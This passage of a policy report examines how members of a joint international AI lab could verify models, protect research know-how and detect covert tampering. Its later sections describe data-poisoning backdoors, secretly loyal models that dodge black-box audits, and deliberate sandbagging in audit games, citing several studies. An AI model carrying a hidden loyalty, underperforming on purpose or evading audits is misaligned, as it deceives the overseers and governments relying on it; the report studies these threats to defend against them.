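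4. Technicians from both countries load everything into a sealed machine, and each side checks the attestation of its software. They first run a deliberately biased model to make sure that the machine can return a fail.
5. The machine runs the real test, tells all the members "pass" or "fail", and erases the disputes, the answers and its copy of the weights.

An impartial model would fail by chance about one time in 100. A model that favoured the United States in 60 per cent of pairs would pass about one time in 100, but one that favoured it in only 53 per cent would pass more than four times in five, so Japan would need a much longer test to detect a slight bias. A pass also wouldn't rule out bias in disputes over subjects that Japan didn't think to include, or a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers.

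Each result reveals a single bit, and a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could copy the weights this way. Know-how would be easier to steal. If Japan could run any program it liked inside the machine, it might test whether the model uses a certain design, and the result could save it months of research. The lab would have to restrict tests to the model's answers and limit how many tests each member may run.

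If the model fails, the lab learns that something is wrong but not what. Japan would have to show the lab some of the disputes to help it find the problem, but the lab could then train the model to settle only those disputes fairly. Japan should therefore write several sets of disputes and keep the unused ones for later tests.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried much of this procedure on a real model in *Double Blind Evals*. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied secret questions that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous subjects. The model and the questions went into an enclave on a single Nvidia chip in Google's cloud, where Google couldn't read the questions and the evaluators couldn't read the weights. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, decrypted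 and graded the answers, so they saw the answers themselves and not only a pass or fail result.

The method lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google couldn't fully meet this condition because rebuilding its model from open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code it couldn't inspect.

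Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the enclave's attestation. Their method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against the user, but here the cloud provider owned the model under test. AVERI could reasonably accept this in a voluntary pilot. A defence ministry that suspected the host of cheating would want a machine from someone else, and might want its own engineers to guard it.

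### What inspectors could use now

Most of the proposed technology isn't ready, though members willing to let people into the building could begin with simpler methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its large data centres: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that those most useful for verifying treaties are the least developed.

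| Method | State of development | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Ready, but can't provide continuous monitoring | Ansari |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Nearly ready, though nobody knows how well they would work | Baker and colleagues |
| Secret tests of a small model in an enclave | Piloted in 2026 | Trask and colleagues |
| Enclaves that can verify work across a large cluster | Needs more research | Ansari |
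| Taps on the cables between chips | Needs more research, but could work with existing chips | Baker and colleagues |
| Meters built into AI chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more to spread | Ansari |
| Chips that start a training run only if several governments approve | Speculative | Ansari |

A joint lab might not have to wait as long as these estimates suggest, because it needs new chips only for its own data centres, while a worldwide treaty needs them in most of the world's. The lab also knows where its chips are, whereas treaty inspectors would have to look for hidden sites. However, inspecting the lab wouldn't reveal any secret data centres that members ran at home.

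*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for starting with physical access, which can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can't yet rely on a chip's attestation can watch its installation, seal the cabinet and point a camera at it. But each visit brings more people close to the weights. Inspectors can interview staff elsewhere, though this depends on staff feeling free to speak.

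The science of testing may hold inspectors back longer than the hardware does. The same report warns that researchers don't yet know how to verify many of the properties governments care about. Even a perfectly secure machine can only give a reliable result for the property the test measures.

### The plan for a CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, is one of the few detailed plans that match access to risk. It proposes a laboratory owned mainly by European states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as possible founding members, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its research would fall into two security tiers. Lower-tier programmes would mostly work with universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes, which might produce knowledge with military uses, would almost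 always use in-house teams, often in secure buildings, with very little outside collaboration. A partner's access would depend on how much the lab trusted it and on its staff's security clearances.

The lab would release its models in one of three ways as they grew more capable:

- At first it would publish them openly, so that small companies could build on them.
- If a model were too dangerous to publish, the lab would license the weights to qualified firms, which would help to fund the research in return.
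- If a model raised extreme security concerns, the lab would keep the weights and sell only its answers.

This sequence makes sense for preventing misuse, but it gives members the least evidence about the models they have most reason to worry about. Any member could examine a published model in its own laboratory. To examine a licensed model, a member might have to rely on whichever firms held a licence, and some countries might have no such firms. Members could only query the most dangerous models through an interface, unless the lab gave them separate inspection rights.

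Petropoulos and colleagues do provide for oversight. Representatives of the member states would sit on the main board, and votes could partly reflect how much each country had paid. Two boards of independent experts would advise them. One of these, the Mission Alignment Board, would carry out internal audits and publish parts of them without interference from management. But these audits would concentrate on strategy, and the members would have to rely on experts they jointly appoint. That may be enough for European states that already share courts and a budget. A lab with both the United States and China as members would need some way for each to check the experts' work.

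### Equal rights or tiers

Equal inspection rights are easier to justify, since every member has paid for the model and a dangerous one could harm them all. They also spread the lab's secrets. If nine members each sent three experts to study the internals, 27 people would go home knowing how the model works, and the least careful government would have as many secrets to leak as any other.

Tiers reduce that number, but they leave some members with assurances they can't check, as the F-35's buyers found. Tiers also tend to favour the wrong countries from a security point of view, because the states with the most AI experts would have the strongest claim to the top tier and are also the best able to turn what they see into a model of their own.

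Members could instead have equal rights to test the model but not to study its internals. Each could submit the same number of pass-or-fail tests and see every result, because those results leak very little. Only a small team drawn from several countries would study the internals, and the people on it would accept limits on where they could work afterwards. A government that distrusted the team's findings could still run its own tests, but they wouldn't reveal something the team had missed if it showed only in the internals.

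A right to inspect is of little use to a state with no experts to send. It could borrow experts from a larger ally, but the ally would then have a second chance to learn the lab's secrets and could choose what to report. Several small states could share a team, or they could hire a private evaluator such as AVERI, as long as it didn't also depend on the host for money or computing power. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether a state is complying, but point out that each side must trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out, which UNSCOM failed to do.

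Small states can also contribute tests that larger ones might not think of. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in the same project as AVERI and tested Google's model with a secret set of questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Writing the questions required more knowledge of the country than of neural networks. A trade ministry in Lisbon could write 500 imaginary disputes without employing an AI researcher, but it would need one to check whether the machine grading the answers could be trusted.

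## Research know-how that leaves with returning staff

Inspectors who study a model's internals go home knowing part of how the lab built it. The lab's own researchers will know far more, and most will eventually leave. Some will return to a national AI programme, much as British bomb designers went home after 1945.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

An hour of talk contains about 9,000 words, or some 50 kilobytes of text. That is roughly one forty-millionth the size of a two-terabyte model, but it could include the lab's most valuable secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is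 to steal.

An idea's exposure depends more on things like how many staff need it for their work and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. As soon as rivals could use a model trained to reason before it answers, they could see that such training was worthwhile. But a subtle change to the training process may leave no visible trace in the finished product.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply the method, but a thief who lacks these could sell it to someone who has them.

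### What know-how is worth

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a country whose methods were 18 months behind would need 2<sup>18/8</sup>, or about 4.8, times as much computing power to train an equally good model. Know-how would therefore be especially valuable to a member that was short of chips.

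The estimate is several years old, and progress may have sped up since. It also includes published methods, so a lab's secrets account for only part of the gain.

The RAND report uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to show what good methods can do. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because the company's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Knowing in advance which experiments to skip would save a programme much of that earlier work.

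### Forty-four routes to a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their report on existing literature, interviews and a May 2025 workshop with twenty experts in AI research and security, half of whom attended in person in San Francisco. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of five different strengths and how well each set of defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted the defences that looked too weak or too strong. The results are organized expert opinion that nobody tested by attacking a real lab.

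The report lists 44 routes of attack, most of them carried over from RAND's earlier work on weights. Six are specific to know-how:

- approaching former employees
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- planting training data that makes a model collect or release secrets

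The experts consistently ranked human sources, including employees who give something away by accident, as the greatest threat. They thought even an amateur with a $1,000 budget could exploit former employees. A. Q. Khan, himself a former employee, wrote to his old colleagues for details he was missing.

RAND's definition of theft covers only unauthorized transfers. That works for a company, but a member of a joint lab may have lent it a researcher so that she would return with new skills. Unless the founding agreement specifies what she may use at home, neither she nor the lab will know whether she has broken a rule.

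### Two recent prosecutions

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. He uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Ding downloaded the pages to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

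In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. Ding was appealing when the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The remaining convictions don't fully support the former CIA officer's statement to senators that an engineer had taken Google's secrets for China, because they establish only the theft.

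Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Ding had kept copying files for about a year and left a record of uploads. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against an engineer who took home only what he remembered.

The second case, at OpenAI, has not reached trial. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that staff found a listening device on 30 September 2026 in a conference room that executives use. According to an FBI affidavit, someone had plugged it into the back of a television, and a hidden camera later filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, checking it. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or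 customer data. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

The judge first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that their investigation may not be over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows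 Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Encrypted weights and limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the device from recording a meeting, whoever planted it. In both cases, prosecutors have so far struggled to connect an engineer's conduct to a foreign government. A seconded researcher's connection to her government would be obvious from the start, but it would not prove espionage, because her government was supposed to send her.

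### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for know-how, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions for know-how | Burden on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intrusions | Very small |
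| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Formal compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; soundproof and shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; review of publications | Heavy |
| 5 | Isolated buildings; nobody works in two of the top compartments; no remote work; travel restrictions and housing on site | Severe |

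At level 2, need-to-know sharing relies mostly on habit, and a curious colleague may still be able to open the files. By level 4, each compartment has its own encryption and the operating system enforces the boundary, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read another compartment's work. Unless colleagues talked, a planted spy would then get only one area of research.

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. The ban on working in two compartments is particularly awkward for AI, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.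 Many joint labs would probably end up with a similar split, since few good researchers would agree to live on site and give up travel.

Compartments limit what each employee knows, but a member state with staff in every compartment can combine their knowledge once they return home. The lab could confine each member state's staff to a few compartments, though the states would then argue over who got the best ones.

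### Stated ideas and practised skill

Some know-how is hard to pass on even when its owner wants to. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes this argument about bombs. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that documents and computer programs were not enough without the judgement to know when to trust a calculation. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still had to redo much of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill could fade, and nuclear weapons would be, in a limited sense, uninvented.

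Part of the Soviet delay came from finding uranium and building plants, so missing skill doesn't explain all of it. But the distinction between facts and skill also applies to AI. A researcher can tell a colleague in one sentence that a certain way of filtering data improves a model. It is much harder to explain how she knows whether to suspect the data, a faulty chip or the settings when a training run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong.

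AI models have probably made it easier for returning researchers to reproduce a lab's methods at home. Models now write much of the code at leading labs and run many of the experiments. A returning researcher can describe an idea to a model, and it may have a working version on a small network within days, even if nobody in her national programme has done anything similar. Nuclear weapons designers in the 1990s had no such help. The remaining difficulty is judging what will work in very large training runs. Some methods that work on a small network fail on a big one, and few people have seen enough expensive failures to predict which. One returning researcher might bring home only part of that judgement, while ten from the same team could bring most of it.

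### Research logs and AI assistants

AI agents also leave a written record of much that researchers used to keep in their heads, including what they tried, why, and how it failed. If 1,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, at four bytes per token, they would produce 17 gigabytes of text a day, or a terabyte about every two months. For a thief who wants breadth, these logs are a better target than any one researcher, because she will remember the conclusions of her own experiments but forget most of the details.

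The logs are large and easy to keep in one place, so a lab can protect them much as it protects weights. An AI assistant that can search them is harder to secure, because it can reduce a year of failed experiments to a page, which someone could photograph or memorize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants may reveal secrets from one compartment to staff in another, and report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about this. Their fourth security level bans coding assistants that run on outside computers, and even their second restricts the use of secret methods as training data.

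A joint lab could give every compartment a separate assistant with access to only that compartment's files. Each would be less useful than one with access to records of everyone's mistakes. The lab would also have to keep research logs out of the training data for the model it offers to members. Otherwise a ministry might learn the lab's methods by asking the model.

### A three-year posting

Suppose Canada lends the lab a researcher for three years to work on choosing and mixing training data. Canada's national programme has 10,000 chips and methods that are 18 months behind the lab's. The lab divides its research into five compartments that contribute equally to its lead, and she works in one of them.

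The table shows how many chips Canada would need, using its old methods, to match what its 10,000 chips could do with her help, assuming the rate of progress in RAND's report. The right-hand column assumes that she first spends a year on unrelated work, while the national programme improves on its own as fast as the lab did.

| Knowledge she passes on | Without a delay | After a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
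| All five compartments | 47,600 chips | 16,800 chips |
| Only her own compartment | 13,700 chips | 11,100 chips |

Compartments and a delay each greatly reduce what Canada gains, and together they leave it with a gain of only 11 per cent. These figures are probably too high, since they count all of the lab's lead as secret and easy to explain. But the protection depends on conditions the lab doesn't control. If Canada's programme had made no progress during the year, the delay would have achieved very little. If Canada had placed one researcher in each compartment and they had all returned together, it could have gained the full 47,600.

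On her last day at the lab, a researcher hands in her computer and notes, and an official reminds her of her obligations. She returns to Ottawa and keeps her promises. A few months later, a colleague proposes an experiment she knows the lab tried for six months without success. If she warns him, she reveals a secret. If she says she can't discuss it, he may guess. She could let him go ahead, but few people would let a friend waste six months, and her employer would be paying for it.

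### Rules for returning staff

Any delay would have to restrict a returning researcher's work rather than her movements, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people's freedom to leave any country and forbids governments from arbitrarily keeping them out of their own. During the delay, the lab could pay her to teach, study the safety of older models or do research in a different field. If 300 researchers served three-year postings, about 100 would leave each year. Paying each of them for a one-year delay would mean 400 salaries for 300 working researchers, which may be affordable for a lab that spends billions on chips. Ambitious people might object more to losing a year in a fast-moving field than to their pay.

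Limits on a researcher's later work last longer but are harder to enforce. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. A treaty could create stronger obligations, but the researcher's home government would have to enforce them against itself, possibly in a secret programme. The lab could pay her in instalments and stop if she broke the rules, but a ministry that wanted her knowledge could easily replace the money. A narrow ban, such as a year without working on data mixtures, would interfere less with her right to choose her work than a ban on all AI research.

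Publication review can catch a paper that would reveal one of the lab's methods to everyone, including states outside the partnership, but it can't stop returning staff from telling colleagues about the method in private. A national programme that wanted to keep its gains to itself would not publish them anyway. Refusing to approve a paper may also confirm that its idea is correct. If every review took months, scientists who need publications for their careers might prefer to work elsewhere.

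The lab could use canary traps to catch people who break the rules, a measure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at their fourth level. Security staff give each group a slightly different version of a secret, then see which version turns up outside. In research, a false detail could mislead honest colleagues for weeks. The lab would also be deliberately deceiving employees of its co-owners, who could fairly complain if they found out.

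A member country's travel rules could also stop staff from returning to the lab. Under China's new exit bans, a researcher who visited her family halfway through her posting might be unable to leave China again, whatever she had agreed with the lab.

Strict rules would also remove one of the main reasons to join. A country with little AI industry may care more about getting 50 experienced researchers back than about access to the model. If the lab forbade them to use what they had learned, that country would be paying for training it couldn't use.

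A schedule might work better than a long ban. The lab could let returning staff use most methods after a year, and give every member a written account of those methods at the same time. Members with few people in the lab would fall less far behind, and a researcher in Ottawa could soon answer her colleague honestly. The agreement would need a short list of exceptions, not necessarily the methods that save the most computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a model after its main training, because these are cheap enough for a small group to apply to a model that anyone can download. The lab could reserve work on the most dangerous of these for permanent, directly hired staff, so that fewer people who know them have government jobs to return to.

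## Covert tampering with a jointly trained model

Without stealing any secrets, a member government could covertly change the lab's model so that it favoured that government, failed its rivals at a critical moment, or obeyed a signal that only that government knew. The other members would then install the altered model in their own ministries.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) separates sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest subversion is a general political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until a particular input appears. The worst is a secret loyalty, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators,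 auditors or users knowing. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models couldn't yet scheme for someone on their own initiative, but expected that to change soon.

### Why a member might prefer tampering to theft

A stolen model soon becomes outdated, and the thief needs chips to run it. A tampered model runs on the victims' chips, does their real work, and may keep its value to the attacker for longer. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that once models train their successors, a loyal model can pass on its loyalty without further effort by the attacker. Tampering is also harder to attribute than theft. A copy of the weights in a foreign data centre incriminates the data centre's operator, while a few hundred strange documents in a dataset from the public web could have come from anyone.

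Unlike an outside attacker, a member has to use the joint model itself, so sabotaging it makes little sense unless the member has a better one at home. But a member would have much better control over the tampering, because membership can give someone inside the lab access to the mostly private data used in the later stages of training. An attacker who plants material on the public web can't tell whether it will survive the lab's filters or have the intended effect, an approach Banerjee and Aarne compare to "spray and pray".

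### Crypto AG and Dual_EC

States have tampered with shared technology before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and arranged for many customers to receive machines whose codes the agencies could break. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

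Clues had been public for decades. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and the *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account of the rigging in 1995. Some of the company's engineers had noticed that the ciphers were weaker than they should have been. Proof came only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on a secret CIA history and the recollections of German officials. Most customers had no way to check the machines, and many kept buying them. The two owners also argued over selling weakened machines to allies, which the Americans wanted to do and the Germans were uneasy about.

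Dual_EC is closer to a joint lab, because committees approved it. It was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rule for addition. At each step it calculates *s*Q for its output and *s*P for its next secret number. Suppose someone knows a number *e* such that P = *e*Q. They can take the output point and multiply it by *e*:

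*e* × *s*Q = *s* × *e*Q = *s*P

That gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict everything it produces from then on. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but they can recover those bits by trying at most 65,536 possibilities. Anyone who chooses P and Q together can easily know *e*, while nobody else can feasibly work it out.

The US standards agency, NIST, published the random number generator Dual_EC in 2006 with points that came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and an international standard also included it. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, showed that there could be a secret number, *e*, that would let its holder predict the generator's output, though not that anyone had it. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness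 and had become the standard's "sole editor". NIST quickly advised against using Dual_EC and dropped it the next year. The weakness is proven, but nobody has publicly shown that the NSA holds *e* or has used it.

A later incident shows the risk to whoever plants a backdoor. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's version of the constant Q, probably taking over the ability to read the traffic. A member that planted a hidden signal in a shared model would be running that model too, so it would be at risk if another state found the signal.

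### How little altered data it takes

Two researchers could find the flaw in Dual_EC because they had only two elliptic-curve points to examine. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can identify a behaviour by inspecting them in the same way.

Very little data is enough to put a backdoor into a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite research, led by Anthropic, in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the number needed hardly grew with the size of the model. They estimate that if a very large model were trained on 100 trillion tokens, behind a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of malicious text, an attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as many documents, or 250,000. These would still make up only about three millionths of the data. A stricter filter would discard more harmless text, and a lab that wrongly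 removed just 1 per cent would lose a trillion tokens. Nobody has published such an experiment on a frontier model, and giving a model a complicated loyalty probably takes more data than adding a simple backdoor.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three small models a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users who already held extreme views to commit extreme acts that would help the politician, and behaved normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it. A fixed set of question-based tests found nothing, even when the auditors knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. When the auditors knew the politician's name instead, the best test succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

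Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out the altered examples even when they made up 3 per cent of the data, although it made more mistakes as the share fell. Three per cent is still about 10,000 times the share in Banerjee and Aarne's estimate. They also describe an experiment in which a model failed to filter out altered examples even after researchers had told it exactly what to look for.

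### Five models and 240 hours

The UK AI Security Institute ran one of the more realistic tests of whether people can find hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three were honest, but the red team had given some of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models.

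After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, questioning the models and measuring their internal activity, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. False accusations would matter most in a joint lab, where accusing a model would in effect mean accusing a government of tampering.

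Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was more useful as a remedy for sandbagging than as proof of it. It would not remove a hidden preference for one country.

Detection had worked better in an earlier Anthropic test, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it.

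Later work used AI auditors, which can repeat a test many times. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. On the hardest group of models, the average across the tools was 22.2 per cent. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so today's models would probably do better, though attackers have them too.

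Tools that examined the models' internals did no better than the best tools that relied on questioning the models. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but Anthropic's successful teams also had the training data. Records of what a model was trained on may therefore be more useful to a joint lab than additional access to the weights.

### Signed records of data and code

A lab can make a record of training that no single member could alter unnoticed:

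1. Each member delivers its data with a note of where and when it was collected and, if an AI model wrote it, which model. The lab computes a digital fingerprint of the file and the member signs it.
2. The lab logs every filter it applies and every change it makes to the data.
3. At each training step, the lab's computers record fingerprints of the data, the code, and the weights before and after.
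4. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks all the later ones. Every member keeps its own copy of the latest fingerprint.

Saving the weights at every step would be impractical, since a two-terabyte model trained for a million steps would need two million terabytes of storage. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a short mathematical summary of the weights, designed so that a change small enough to escape it would have to alter many weights at once. An occasional check of the calculation would then be more likely to catch the change. On a model with two billion weights, the method increased training time by at most 19%. A disguised program signs the record, and the method relies on the trainer being unable to reverse-engineer that program, which is a weak assumption if the trainer works for a state. A joint lab could have each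 member sign the record on its own hardware.

Random numbers are another possible route for tampering, as Dual_EC shows. Training uses them to set the starting weights and the order of the data, and a member that chose them could try many and keep the ones that suited it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, have the trainer commit to the random seed in advance. In a joint lab, every member could submit a sealed number, and the lab would then open them all and add them together to make the seed. The total is unpredictable as long as at least one member chose honestly and nobody is allowed to withdraw.

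### Approval by several nations

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one party to authorize changes to training data, changes to the filters and the release of a new model. A joint lab could require signatures from at least three members, much as it might pair custodians from different countries. Members could also regularly recheck the model's fingerprint to detect whether someone has swapped in another version.

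Joint review and signing works best for things that people can read. Experts from three countries can go through a few thousand lines of training code, but nobody can read 100 trillion tokens. The experts' signatures on a dataset that large would show only that it hadn't changed since they signed.

Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, labs would hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated screening had cleared it, and people would review anything flagged. The draft states that reliably detecting hostile data is an open research problem and that the best available measures are not enough against a sophisticated attacker. It calls for labs to fund research in the hope of breakthroughs. A joint lab would have to treat its members' contributions as outside data, which some members might find insulting.

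Reviewing the filters is also difficult. Banerjee and Aarne advise keeping filters secret and dividing the work among separate teams, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can prepare data that gets past it. But a member asked to approve a filter will want to see how it works. The lab could let each member examine only some of the filters, with at least two members checking each one.

The members would also have to agree on what the model is supposed to do, or they couldn't say which changes count as tampering. Under Forethought's plan, the model's basic aims need a two-thirds vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. If the aims were written down, auditors could test the model against them.

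### Repeating parts of the training

A training record could be internally consistent but false if the lab's computers logged one thing and did another. Inspectors can test for this by rerunning parts of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for checking scientific work, the trainer commits to fingerprints of the model's saved states. A random draw then decides which segments to check, so the trainer can't prepare honest versions of only those. The inspector loads the state at the start of a segment, repeats the steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the recorded end state.

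Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and inspectors repeat 200 of them, chosen at random. They have a better than 99 per cent chance of repeating at least one tampered segment if someone tampered with 250, but only a 2 per cent chance if someone tampered with one. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, tampering would probably work best near the end of training, because no later training would wear it away. The inspectors should therefore always repeat the last segments and choose the rest at random.

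Abecassis and colleagues project a cost of $6.6 billion for a training run in 2028, so repeating 2 per cent of it would cost about $130 million. The inspectors would need the weights, so they would have to work inside the weight enclave or at a second site just as secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running part of the training to confirm that a country trained its model to follow agreed rules of behaviour, such as never carrying out a military first strike.

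Chips of different types round numbers differently, so an honest repeat of a computation on another type of chip never gives exactly the same result. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures these differences on ten kinds of chip and sets a limit above which a difference counts as tampering. The method caught every attack tested and wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest work. It required 14.3 per cent more computing in the main test, which adapted an existing model rather than training one from scratch. A committee checks the work, and the method assumes that most of its members are honest, so three members of a five-nation committee could collude to approve tampering.

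Repeating the training shows that the lab used the data and code it declared. If a member's declared data contained hidden material from the start, the repeat would reproduce the tampering and pass the check.

### Audit teams from rival members

Since records can't establish what is in the data, the members also need people to examine the finished model. Each member could send its own team or share one with other members. The teams would work separately at the secured site, and each would submit a sealed report before seeing any other team's.

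Several teams are much more likely than one to find a hidden loyalty if they work differently. If each had a 58 per cent chance of finding it, the best overall rate in *AuditBench*, four independent teams would all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. At 22 per cent, the rate on the hardest models, they would all miss it 37 per cent of the time. In practice, the teams would use many of the same tools and share some blind spots. More teams also mean more false alarms. If each team wrongly accused a clean model one time in five, at least one of the four would do so 59 per cent of the time.

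The lab would need to know how reliably each audit team could detect tampering. Before each audit, it could add practice models to the set the team would examine, some clean and some with hidden behaviours the lab had implanted. A team that reported tampering in half the clean models would have trouble persuading anyone that the real model had been tampered with. The lab would have to guard the practice models closely, since the altered ones would be working examples of tampering.

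Auditors in a joint lab have the advantage of a short list of suspects. Lamerton and Roger found that giving auditors the right name helped. In another of their tests, auditors who also knew what triggered the loyalty got a loyal response 18 per cent of the time with the right politician's name and 4 to 8 per cent with four others. A joint lab could run the same tests for each member and look for one that stood out. The method would work less well if several members resembled the favoured country, or if the loyalty was to a company or a person.

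Members could also monitor the people who might order the tampering. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that attackers would use the lab's own AI researchers for the technical work, and notes that they would have to give those researchers fairly plain instructions. The lab could keep all these instructions and let auditors from other members search them, though this wouldn't catch someone who prepared the data outside the lab.

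### Is a joint lab safer than a national one?

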